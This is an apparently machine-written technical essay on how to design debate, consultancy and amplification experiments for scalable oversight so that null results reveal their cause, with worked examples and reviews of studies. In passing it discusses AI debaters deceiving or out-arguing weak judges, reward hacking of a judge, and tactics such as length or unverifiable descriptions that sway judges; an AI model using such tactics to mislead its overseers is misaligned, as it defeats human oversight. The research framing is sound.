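# Designing debate and amplification experiments so that negative results are informative

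## Debate, amplification and how they are tested

Debate and amplification are two methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system on work that its supervisor cannot reliably check alone. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge, who decides which answer is right. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, passes those to copies of an AI system and builds an answer from the replies. Researchers have since tested debate many times, with either people or weaker AI models as judges, and a good share of the tests found no benefit.

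Developers need such methods because of how they train language models. People, or other models standing in for them, rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever earns a high rating. This works as long as the rater can tell good work from bad. Suppose a reviewer at a payments company must decide whether a 50,000-line program written by a model ever saves a customer's card number unencrypted. She can follow any single function, but she cannot read them all in the week she has, and a trial run may miss a fault that appears only under rare conditions. If she approves programs that look tidy, and the developer trains the model on her approvals, the model learns to write tidy-looking programs. Her question still has a correct answer, and the model may be able to find it, but she needs a way to get that answer from a model she has no reason to trust.

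### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each agent plays to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

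In the reviewer's case, one agent claims that the program never stores a card number unencrypted. The other points to a function that copies whole payment records into an error log. The first replies that only the test suite calls this function, and the second quotes the line where the live checkout calls it. The reviewer now has only two short passages to read. Irving and colleagues propose the same approach for questions too large to show the judge. The agents reveal small pieces of the material, on condition that they cannot fake them.

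The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and a model trained by debating itself, with the judge's verdicts as its reward, should drift towards honest answers. After training, the model's opening answer is enough, and the debate no longer has to be run. As Irving and colleagues say, only experiments can settle whether the claim holds for a given judge and kind of question.

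Theory gives some reason for hope about debate. Suppose one agent, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge has no time to count. Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one half is false too, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about twenty halvings a single number remains, which the judge can test. More generally, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation (polynomial in the size of the question) can settle any problem in the class PSPACE by watching a debate between perfect players. PSPACE covers everything that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who looks at answers directly can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The result for debate depends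 heavily on the players being perfect, since Bob must always know which half is wrong, and real debaters may not. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts a resulting problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020, called obfuscated arguments. These are false arguments so long and intricate that the honest side can give no short rebuttal.

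Several recent experiments use a variant called proposer–critic debate. In the version used in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes a solution and argues for it, a critic reads the solution and agrees or disagrees, and the judge rules the solution correct or incorrect rather than choosing between rival answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game to train one model, which plays both roles, on mathematics problems. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The reward is not checked against a correct answer, so fooling the judge is rewarded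 as much as being right.

### Consultancy and direct question answering

A judge who does well after a debate might have done as well with one adviser, or with none. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a baseline called consultancy to measure what the opposing debater adds. The experimenter assigns a single expert an answer to argue for, which is correct half the time. The judge, who knows that the answer may be wrong, questions the expert and then decides.

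Much of the protocol in their experiment consists of small rules. The judge had to answer a two-choice question about a short story that only the debaters had read. This information asymmetry stood in for a difference in ability. The judge first wrote down how probable each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and the judge and debaters took turns until the judge chose to stop. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be verified quotations from the story. A consultant had twice as much of each, so that the judge received the same amount of text per round in debate and consultancy.

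The judge gave a probability for the answers and scored log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stays at 50% and stops immediately scores −1, while one who reaches 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.32, minus the penalty for extra rounds. The formula rewards judges for reporting what they believe, and the penalty gives them a reason to stop when another round is unlikely to help much. Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer.

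In consultancy, an expert must argue for falsehoods half of the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model can slide into telling people what they want to hear. The setup may look artificial, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar structure in everyday use, where a person questions one model and then accepts or rejects its answer. Because the assignments are split evenly, accuracy under consultancy is the average of accuracy in the truthful sessions and accuracy in the false ones. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% in the first and 0% in the second, which averages to 50%, the same as chance. In open consultancy the model chooses its own answer, so the same judge scores exactly as well as the model.

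The simplest baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers without help from the stronger model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared it with debate and both kinds of consultancy, using weaker language models as judges. Debate helps the judge on average only if it beats this baseline.

### Amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a way to train a model, X, with help from a person, H. H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the reply and writes the next subquestion, and after a fixed number of these H answers the original question. X is then trained to produce H's answer directly from the original question. The next round starts with a better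 X, so H can delegate harder subquestions. X answers at random at first, so the method can start only because H can answer some easy questions unaided. After that, further improvement depends on H and the copies of X together giving better answers than X alone.

Splitting the question into smaller ones is called decomposition. H need not see all the material. Christiano and colleagues give the example of identifying the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, which H can do by asking about smaller and smaller parts. Our reviewer might ask one copy which functions receive a card number, then ask a separate copy for each function whether it writes to disk. With these questions, the reviewer could miss a fault that arises only when two harmless-looking functions interact.

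Amplification has no contest for a judge to decide. The human gives the final answer, and an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, whereas in a debate the agents answering subquestions are each defending a position on the main question. An experimenter can also run one round of amplification without any training, by splitting a question, combining the answers to its parts and scoring the result.

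The 2018 tests of amplification covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program replaced H, the human. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers, which is good evidence that the training loop is stable. The tests provide no evidence about people, and Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks.

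### A weak judge, a strong model and a hidden answer key

Scalable oversight is for situations in which nobody can check the answer, so nobody can check whether the oversight worked either. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a way around this that Cotra proposed in 2021, called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The weaker group tries to get reliable work out of the model, with no help from the experts and no access to anything they have written. The experts only grade the outcome at the end. In one example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

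Most experiments simplify this by replacing the experts with an answer key that holds the ground truth, meaning the correct answer. For the payments program, the experimenter could plant the fault herself and see whether a reviewer finds it with the help of two debating models. She may use the key to assign sides and mark verdicts, but the judge must never see it.

The sandwiching design needs a judge who is weak on the task. Bowman and colleagues asked ten people to answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant, with five people assigned to each of two sets of questions. In each group, one person scored far higher unaided than the other four, and higher than the model ever did. The researchers left these two out of the analysis because they were not weak judges. With the assistant's help, the remaining participants beat both their own unaided scores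 and the assistant's.

### What counts as a negative result

The usual outcome measure is a difference between two accuracies:

Δ = (judge accuracy under the protocol) − (judge accuracy under the baseline)

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest agent and a lying agent, who both saw the full image, took turns revealing them. Δ is therefore 29.5 percentage points, measured against random evidence. An honest agent choosing all six pixels would also have beaten random ones, so the same debates would have yielded a smaller Δ against that baseline.

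When Δ is near or below zero, one of three things may have happened. Suppose the judge alone is right 70% of the time, and the experimenter decided beforehand that a change of less than 5 points either way would not matter in practice.

- **No difference detected.** With 100 questions under each condition (separate questions, to keep the arithmetic simple), the judge scores 73% after debate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from 9.5 points worse to 15.5 points better. Debate might be useless, harmful or very useful.
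- **Difference shown to be small.** With 2,000 questions under each condition, the judge scores 70.5% after debate. The interval runs from 2.3 points worse to 3.3 points better, and all of it lies inside the 5-point margin.
- **Protocol did worse.** With the same 2,000 questions, the judge scores 64% after debate. The interval runs from 8.9 to 3.1 points worse, so the debates misled the judge more often than they helped.

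A null result means the experimenter detected no difference, and taken alone it supports only the first of these readings. "Negative result" is broader and also covers cases where the protocol did worse. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments produced both kinds on tasks where judge and debaters saw the same material. One of the weaker judges showed no statistically significant difference between debate and direct question answering. A judge identical to the debaters was less accurate after debate than alone.

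By late 2026 the results for debate are mixed. Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when people debated, but found no difference when GPT-4 did. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, debate beat consultancy throughout, but clearly beat direct question answering only where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Elasky and colleagues found gains for some pairings of debater and judge and none for others. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that a cooperative procedure worked better than debate for the weakest judge but worse for stronger judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues report that people judged more accurately after a debate than before it, while most AI judges showed no comparable gain and some lost accuracy.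 The most encouraging recent result comes from the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate kept the model from exploiting its judge as training went on, but only after they capped the length of the critic's speeches. Without the cap, the critic won almost every round by being long-winded.

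## Why a bare null result leaves the cause open

Suppose the payments company tries debate on 100 programs, half of them with a planted fault. Its reviewers judge 70% of the programs correctly after a debate, and 70% correctly alone. For the debates to have raised that figure, six assumptions all had to hold:

1. The task left room above the baseline. If nobody could have judged the other 30% of programs in the time allowed, no protocol would have helped.
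2. The debaters knew more than the judge. The models had to be better than the reviewers at telling faulty programs from sound ones.
3. The debaters said what they knew. A model that has found the line where a card number reaches the disk helps only if it quotes that line.
4. The judge could use what they said. The reviewer had to understand the line and give it weight.
5. The dishonest debater did not cancel the gain. For each reviewer whom the honest side won over, the other side may have talked someone else out of a correct verdict.
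6. The sample was large enough to show the gain.

From the null result, the company can infer that at least one of the six assumptions probably failed, but not which one. Null results can be common even when each assumption is likely to hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others (an invented figure), all six hold together only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time, so nearly half of such experiments find no gain. A failure of the fifth assumption counts against debate itself. A failure of the first or sixth is evidence about the experiment, and a failure of the second, third or fourth is evidence about these particular models and reviewers, whom the company could train or replace.

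An overall average can also hide a gain that is confined to some cases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people hard questions to answer with help from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This brought no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Those were only a quarter of the total, so a hypothetical gain of 8 points on them would add just 2 points to the average. Recchia and colleagues could detect the effect because they had recorded the model's answer to every question beforehand.

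### A worked example

Developers need to know which assumption failed because different failures need different fixes. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the team that ran the 2023 human debates called later results on tasks without a hidden text "a little bit disappointing" and said that models are not yet very good at judging or debating. Whether a developer trains the judges or the debaters will depend on which they blame for the result.

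Four possible explanations for a null result are that the protocol is useless even with skilled debaters, the debaters were unskilled, the judge ignored the arguments, or the judge had no room to improve. Suppose exactly one is true and the experimenter gives each a 25% chance. The probabilities in this example are invented.

To update these figures by Bayes' rule, the experimenter multiplies each one by the probability of the observed result under that explanation, then rescales them to add up to 100%. A null result is about equally likely under all four explanations, so each figure stays at about 25%. The null result should make her less confident that debate works in this setting, but it gives her no reason to prefer one explanation of the failure to another.

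Now she adds a positive control, a condition in which an effect should appear if the experiment can detect one. She shows the judge critiques she knows are decisive. For a faulty program, the critique quotes the offending line and explains how a card number gets there. For a sound one, it refutes the most plausible accusation. The control succeeds if the judge's accuracy rises clearly above the baseline.

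| Explanation | Before | Chance that the control succeeds | Product | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol useless | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 45% | 5% |
| Debaters unskilled | 25% | 0.9 | 0.225 | 45% | 5% |
| Judge ignores arguments | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% | 45% |
| No room to improve | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% | 45% |

The four products add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the probabilities after success. A judge who ignores arguments will probably ignore decisive ones too, and a judge with no room to improve cannot do better with them, so success makes both explanations unlikely. Failure would have made both more likely by the same amount. The chances are not exactly 1 or 0 because a control can give the wrong result, for instance if the judge misreads a good critique.

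The control cannot separate the first two explanations, since the debaters play no part in it. The experimenter therefore asks people who know where the faults are to read the debate transcripts and record whether the honest debater pointed to the right line. Suppose the probability that they find this in most debates is 0.8 if the protocol is useless, 0.2 if the debaters were unskilled, and 0.5 under either of the other explanations. If they do find it, the probability that the protocol is useless rises from 45% to 72%, the probability that the debaters were unskilled falls from 45% to 18%, and the other two explanations stay at 5% each. She now has a fairly good reason to blame the protocol, which the null result alone did not give her.

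### Positive controls and manipulation checks

Reading the transcripts this way is a manipulation check, a measurement of whether a condition took the form the experimenter intended. Unlike a positive control, which adds a new condition, a manipulation check examines one she has already run. Each of the six assumptions has a measurement that tests it.

| Assumption | Measurement | Sign that the assumption failed |
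|---|---|---|
| Room above the baseline | Accuracy of the judge alone, and of the same judge with all the relevant material | The two figures are close |
| Debaters know more | Accuracy of debaters and judge, each working alone on the same questions | The debaters are no better |
| Debaters say it | Ratings of the transcripts by readers who know the answer | The decisive evidence is missing |
| Judge can use it | Accuracy with critiques known to be decisive | No gain over the baseline |
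| Dishonest side does not cancel it | Accuracy with the honest argument alone, and with both arguments | The gain disappears when the opponent speaks |
| Sample can show it | Confidence interval, set against the smallest gain that would matter | The interval includes both zero and that gain |

An experiment's ordinary conditions can sometimes help narrow down the cause of a null result. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the weakest judge, a small Google model named Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate about a hidden article than alone. It did better when it could read the article, so it had room to improve. The three other judges all gained from debates by the same debater model, so the debates contained useful information. This suggests that the weak judge was the cause, either because it could not follow the arguments or because the dishonest side misled it as often as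 it learned from the honest one.

Elasky and colleagues went further with their null results, which came from two of their five pairings of debaters and judge. They first compared how well the critic and the judge could each tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and found them about equal in both pairings. They then scored transcripts for whether the judge had checked the solution for itself before reaching a correct verdict. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge did so in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It had begun to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

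Elasky and colleagues call these null results "failures to use the signal, not failures to receive it". Their first measurement makes that doubtful, because it found the critic no better than the judge, and such a critic can offer little help even to a careful judge. The second and fourth assumptions both failed in each pairing, so the experiment cannot show whether fixing only one would have been enough. Giving the same judges critiques from a much stronger critic would test the fourth assumption separately.

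### No gain for human judges in 2022

The early experiments with human judges show the problem with leaving out these measurements. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three snippets from the story. The 194 judges, recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question to consult the story and any other help provided.

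Judges alternated between three conditions, with new questions each time. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and the snippets, and 71.7% with the story, the snippets and the arguments. Adding the snippets improved accuracy, but adding the arguments as well did not improve it further.

The snippets served as a partial positive control. Since they raised accuracy, the judges must have had room to improve and been able to use evidence. Parrish and colleagues also included catch trials, which any attentive judge should get right. In the argument condition, these trials paired the wrong answer with an argument or snippets from an unrelated question. The median judge got 88.9% of catch trials right, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the null result.

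It is harder to tell whether the judges ignored the arguments. Of 91 judges who answered a survey, 51 said they had used the arguments and 21 said they had ignored them, either from the start or after being misled too often. The two groups were about equally accurate. The arguments did sway judges, who were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in the argument supporting it. But correct and incorrect arguments were equally long, so this influence did not improve accuracy. No condition tested whether the judges could have used an argument known to be decisive.

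Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format had caused the null result, because each writer had worked without responding to the opposing argument. They said the study was not strong evidence against debate in general, and they ran a second one with rebuttals. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes that study. This time they hired 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. Judges could also abstain.

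The rebuttals did not improve judges' accuracy. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% with the arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. When the researchers changed the bonuses to reward caution, judges ended with 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, whether or not they had seen any arguments. None of the differences between the argument conditions was statistically significant.

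This second null result was more informative than the first because Parrish and colleagues checked what the writers wrote. On a sample of four stories, team members rated the arguments and rebuttals above 7 out of 10 on average. They also found that 90% of the rebuttals for correct answers, and 85% of those for incorrect ones, clearly responded to the opposing argument. Poor writing and missing rebuttals were therefore unlikely causes. The team concluded that for reading comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format", but said it might help on other tasks, such as highly technical ones. The evidence did not fully support this conclusion, because the judges could still search the story themselves and the exchange still ended after one rebuttal.

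### A gain in 2023

Michael and colleagues used QuALITY again with a different protocol, and their study took nearly a year from first pilots to final results. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 0 to 20 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

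| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | One argument per side | One argument and one rebuttal per side | Judge decides when to stop; 2.7 rounds on average |
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Only what the debaters quote |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
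| Baseline | Story and snippets | Story and snippets | Consultancy |
| Accuracy with debate | 71.7% (largest question group) | 72.2% | 84% |
| Accuracy under the baseline | 73.3% (largest question group) | 74.8% | 74% |

The rise from 72% to 84% in the table does not show that longer debates or better debaters improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues warn against comparing these accuracies because they chose their questions differently and hid the story from judges. The baselines also differ. The 2022 experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the story and some well-chosen snippets, while the 2023 experiment tested whether debate does better than consultancy for a judge who cannot open the story, so both results can be right. None of the 2023 judges saw the quotations without the arguments, so that experiment cannot show that the arguments added anything to the quotations.

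The 2023 data can link the better result to one change, the presence of an opponent. Debates and consultancies used the same kind of questions and differed mainly in whether a second expert could object. But the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and did not develop the consultancy baseline until June, and the participants changed over those months. By the time regular feedback sessions began, people were already practised at judging debates but still learning to judge consultancies, which may have made debate look better than it was. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.0487) in an analysis that allowed for differences between judges.

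The evidence for debater skill as the cause is weaker. When GPT-4 debated in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates, compared with 84% with human debaters, and the difference was not significant. Debate with GPT-4 also showed no gain over consultancy, where judges were right in 80% of 76 sessions. That comparison is itself a null result with a wide interval, from debate being about 15 points worse to 10 points better, so it hardly excludes a gain as large as the one with human debaters.

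Here, though, the team had measured enough to suggest a cause. GPT-4 debaters quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, and 35% of what they quoted was repetition, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated them much worse at engaging with the other side (1.6 against 2.5 on a five-point scale). The third assumption had at least partly failed, because the debaters had read the whole story but did not pass on enough of it. GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant did so, which made consultancy an unusually hard baseline to beat.

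Debate length is a less likely cause of a null result than it seems. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. Kenton and colleagues found no significant effect when they cut debates from three turns to one, and where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, removing the rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged. All three studies used AI debaters and fixed the number of turns in advance. Michael and colleagues suggested that debaters avoid lying because the judge can always ask for another round, but nobody has isolated that effect. The judge had stopped after one round in a quarter of their mistaken debate verdicts, but without the same figure for correct verdicts, this does not show that a second round would have helped.

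There is little evidence that the judge's questions help. Kenton and colleagues left the questions out because Khan and colleagues (2024) had found no improvement from them, and Elasky and colleagues found the same in preliminary tests.

The remaining possible cause is that the story was hidden from the judge. This has the best support from other work, since Kenton and colleagues saw a clear gain over the unaided judge only when the judge could not see the text. A direct test would keep the debaters, judges and questions the same and vary only whether the judge may open the story. Each version would also need a condition in which judges see only the quotations, to show whether they gain from the debate or just from the evidence that the debaters select.

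## Baselines and ablations that show where an expected gain was lost

The 2022 and 2023 experiments on QuALITY are hard to compare because each measured debate against a different baseline. An experimenter can avoid this by running a series of baselines on the same questions, each adding one thing to the previous one. The table shows such a series for the payments company, with invented scores for two experiments. The first row is direct question answering, and the third is a simple form of open consultancy.

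| What the reviewer sees | What a change from the row above measures | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the program | | 60% | 60% |
| Also the strong model's verdict | What she gains by trusting the model | 80% | 62% |
| Also the model's defence of its verdict | Whether its reasons help her tell right verdicts from wrong ones | 80% | 62% |
| Also a critique by a second model | What an opponent adds | 75% | 75% |
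| Also replies from both models (full debate) | What the exchange adds | 75% | 75% |

In both experiments, the reviewer is right 60% of the time alone and 75% of the time after a debate, so those two figures don't show how the experiments differ. In Experiment A, the strong model is right 80% of the time, so the reviewer would have done better to copy its verdict. The critique led her to abandon more right verdicts than wrong ones. In Experiment B, the model is right only 62% of the time, and nearly all of the reviewer's gain comes from the critique. The company should replace the critic in Experiment A and keep it in Experiment B.

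An ablation makes the same comparison by starting with the full protocol, removing one part, and running what is left. Elasky and colleagues, for example, deleted the rebuttals from their debates and found that few verdicts changed.

Each row of the ladder also gives the judge more to read, and length alone can sway a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) held a tournament between debaters with target lengths of 100, 200 and 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the longer arguments won more often. In their main experiment they therefore limited debaters to 150 words per turn and consultants to 300, so a three-round transcript had at most 900 words under either protocol.

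Another useful condition is double consultancy, in which two models argue for opposite answers without reading each other's arguments. If debate does better than this, the gain must come from the models' replies to each other, since the judge hears both sides either way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* found double consultancy to be its strongest baseline.

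### Assigned and open consultancy

The consultancy that Michael and colleagues introduced has no place on the ladder, because the experimenter picks the answer and the model has to defend it. To see what difference this makes, let *p* be the share of questions on which the consultant defends the correct answer, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then:

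accuracy = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the reviewer in Experiment A accepts 90% of correct verdicts and rejects 40% of wrong ones. Under assigned consultancy *p* is 0.5, and she scores 65%. Under open consultancy *p* is 0.8, the model's own accuracy, and she scores 80%, although she tells right from wrong equally well in both cases. Her 75% after a debate is therefore 10 points better than assigned consultancy and 5 points worse than open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason, although debate's advantage over it was their most consistent result.

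The formula also shows when a judge does better than simple deference. A judge who accepts every answer scores *p*, so to beat that she must reject more wrong answers than right ones. Our reviewer breaks even, because in every 100 programs she rejects 8 wrong verdicts and 8 right ones. If the model improves to 95% and her error rates stay the same, she will reject 2 wrong verdicts and 9 or 10 right ones. Her accuracy rises to 87.5%, but she would score 95% by accepting every verdict.

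Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should replace assigned consultancy with open consultancy and check that debate improves on it. In his version, the model is trained to pick a side and justify it, and its reward is the judge's probability that the side is correct. After training, the side the model picks is the final answer, with no input from the judge.

The method is meant to work even if the model would prefer to mislead. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, the model gets the most reward by choosing the truth, whatever its aims. If the two cases are equally convincing, a model that wants to mislead can choose the falsehood every time, whereas assigned consultancy would still be right on half of these questions. If the falsehood is more convincing, the model gets the most reward by choosing it, and assigned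 consultancy can do no better than chance either. Roger replies that anyone who knew the truth had no advantage on a question should toss a coin instead of asking the model.

He also describes cases where open consultancy would beat debate. In one, the judge's ratings are noisy. Suppose the judge rates arguments for the truth 0.2 points higher on average than arguments for the falsehood, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point. A judge who compares the two sides of a debate will prefer the true one only about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the noise does best by defending the truth on every question, so it always chooses correctly. This example assumes that seeing the opposing argument doesn't change how convincing the judge finds an argument.

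Another case is a mathematical statement that only a long calculation can settle. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, because half the time the result will support the opponent. An open consultant can calculate first and pick a side afterwards.

Most experiments have used a simpler version in which the model chooses its answer but has not been trained to be convincing. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that the trained version would be harder to beat, and note that even the untrained one has been hard to beat reliably.

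### When the judge lacks the evidence

Khan and colleagues obtained one of the clearest gains for debate between AI models. They followed the 2023 design, with two-choice QuALITY questions about a story that only the debaters could read. A program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. For every turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and submitted the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. In the human part of the main test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

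| Condition | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%. With that as the ceiling and 48% as the floor, debate closed (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62%, of the gap, and assigned consultancy closed about 13%. The human comparison is less clean because the 60% for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, but the 28-point difference is too large for that to matter much. The study had no open consultancy condition.

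The comparison of the 2022 and 2023 experiments left open whether judges had gained from the debate or only from the quotations. Khan and colleagues tested this with an AI judge by running debates with quotations only, with arguments only, and with both. The judge was most accurate with quotations only, well above the standard format that combined the two, and least accurate with arguments only. Consultancy showed the same pattern. For this judge, the arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Khan and colleagues kept them because people find them more natural to read.

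Their study of the human judges' mistakes also points to the quotations. They read the transcript behind each of the 161 wrong verdicts and recorded every cause they could find. In 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often when the story contained a passage that would have settled the question. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. The judge's faulty logic contributed to only 2% of the debate mistakes and 4% of the consultancy mistakes.

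So this was mainly a test of evidence retrieval, in which the judge's difficulty is getting the right passage. A judge who sees the line where a character admits to lying needs little skill to use it. In verification, the judge already has the material and must work out whether a claim about it is true, such as whether the fourth step of a proof follows from the third. The payments reviewer faces both problems. Most of the program is effectively hidden from her, and a debater can help by pointing to the right function, but she must still understand what that function does.

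Retrieval works only if the judge can trust what the debaters retrieve. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. In an experiment described in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), the debaters can see an image that the judge cannot. No program can confirm a description of an image the way it can confirm a quotation, and the paper warns that eloquent descriptions of things that are not in the image could mislead such a judge.

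### When the judge has all the evidence

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gain extends beyond tasks with hidden texts. They drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets and made about five million calls to AI models in total. Three datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read. Five, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, had no article, so the judge and debaters worked from the same text. The ninth used images that everyone could see. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also one of the four models used as judges.

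| Judge | Debate against judge alone, article hidden | Debate against judge alone, nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No gain | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

With images, where only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference (*p* = 0.11). The two middle judges matter most for scalable oversight because they are weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. When no text was hidden from the judge, one of them improved slightly and the other did not, which is at best weak evidence of a small benefit. Khan and colleagues also found no advantage without a hidden text, though only with a judge identical to the debaters.

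Every judge did better by reading the article than by watching a debate about it with the article hidden. Debate was a useful substitute for the evidence the judge lacked, but it did not convey all of the information.

The contrast suggests that debate in this form helped with retrieval much more than with verification. A judge without the article starts close to guessing, and a single good quotation can be enough to answer the question. When nothing is hidden, the judge has already tried the question with its own ability and must use that same ability to decide which debater is right. Debate then helps only if checking an argument is easier for the judge than finding the answer.

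This comparison needs some caution because the two groups of tasks also differed in subject and difficulty. A fairer test would use the same questions with and without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues could have run this test, since they included GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, both with and without an article explaining the answer. However, their significance tests pooled each version with other tasks of its type. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* instead varies the two gaps separately, using models of different sizes to create the capability gap and adjusting how much the judge knows about invented subjects.

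The judges may also have been the problem. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging debates, which would favour the baseline. They tried some simple remedies, but showing the judge up to six worked examples brought no significant improvement. Asking it to reason step by step before its verdict made no difference or reduced accuracy, possibly because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters' better arguments. Training the judge on debates would test this explanation more strongly.

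### When the model chooses its side

To see what happens when the model picks the answer, Kenton and colleagues reused their existing sessions. For open consultancy, they kept the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they marked the debater with that answer as the protagonist. The model's choice was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images, so a judge who always accepted it would have scored the same.

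Under open consultancy, the judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, they followed the model's choice less often, and they were slightly less accurate when that choice was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

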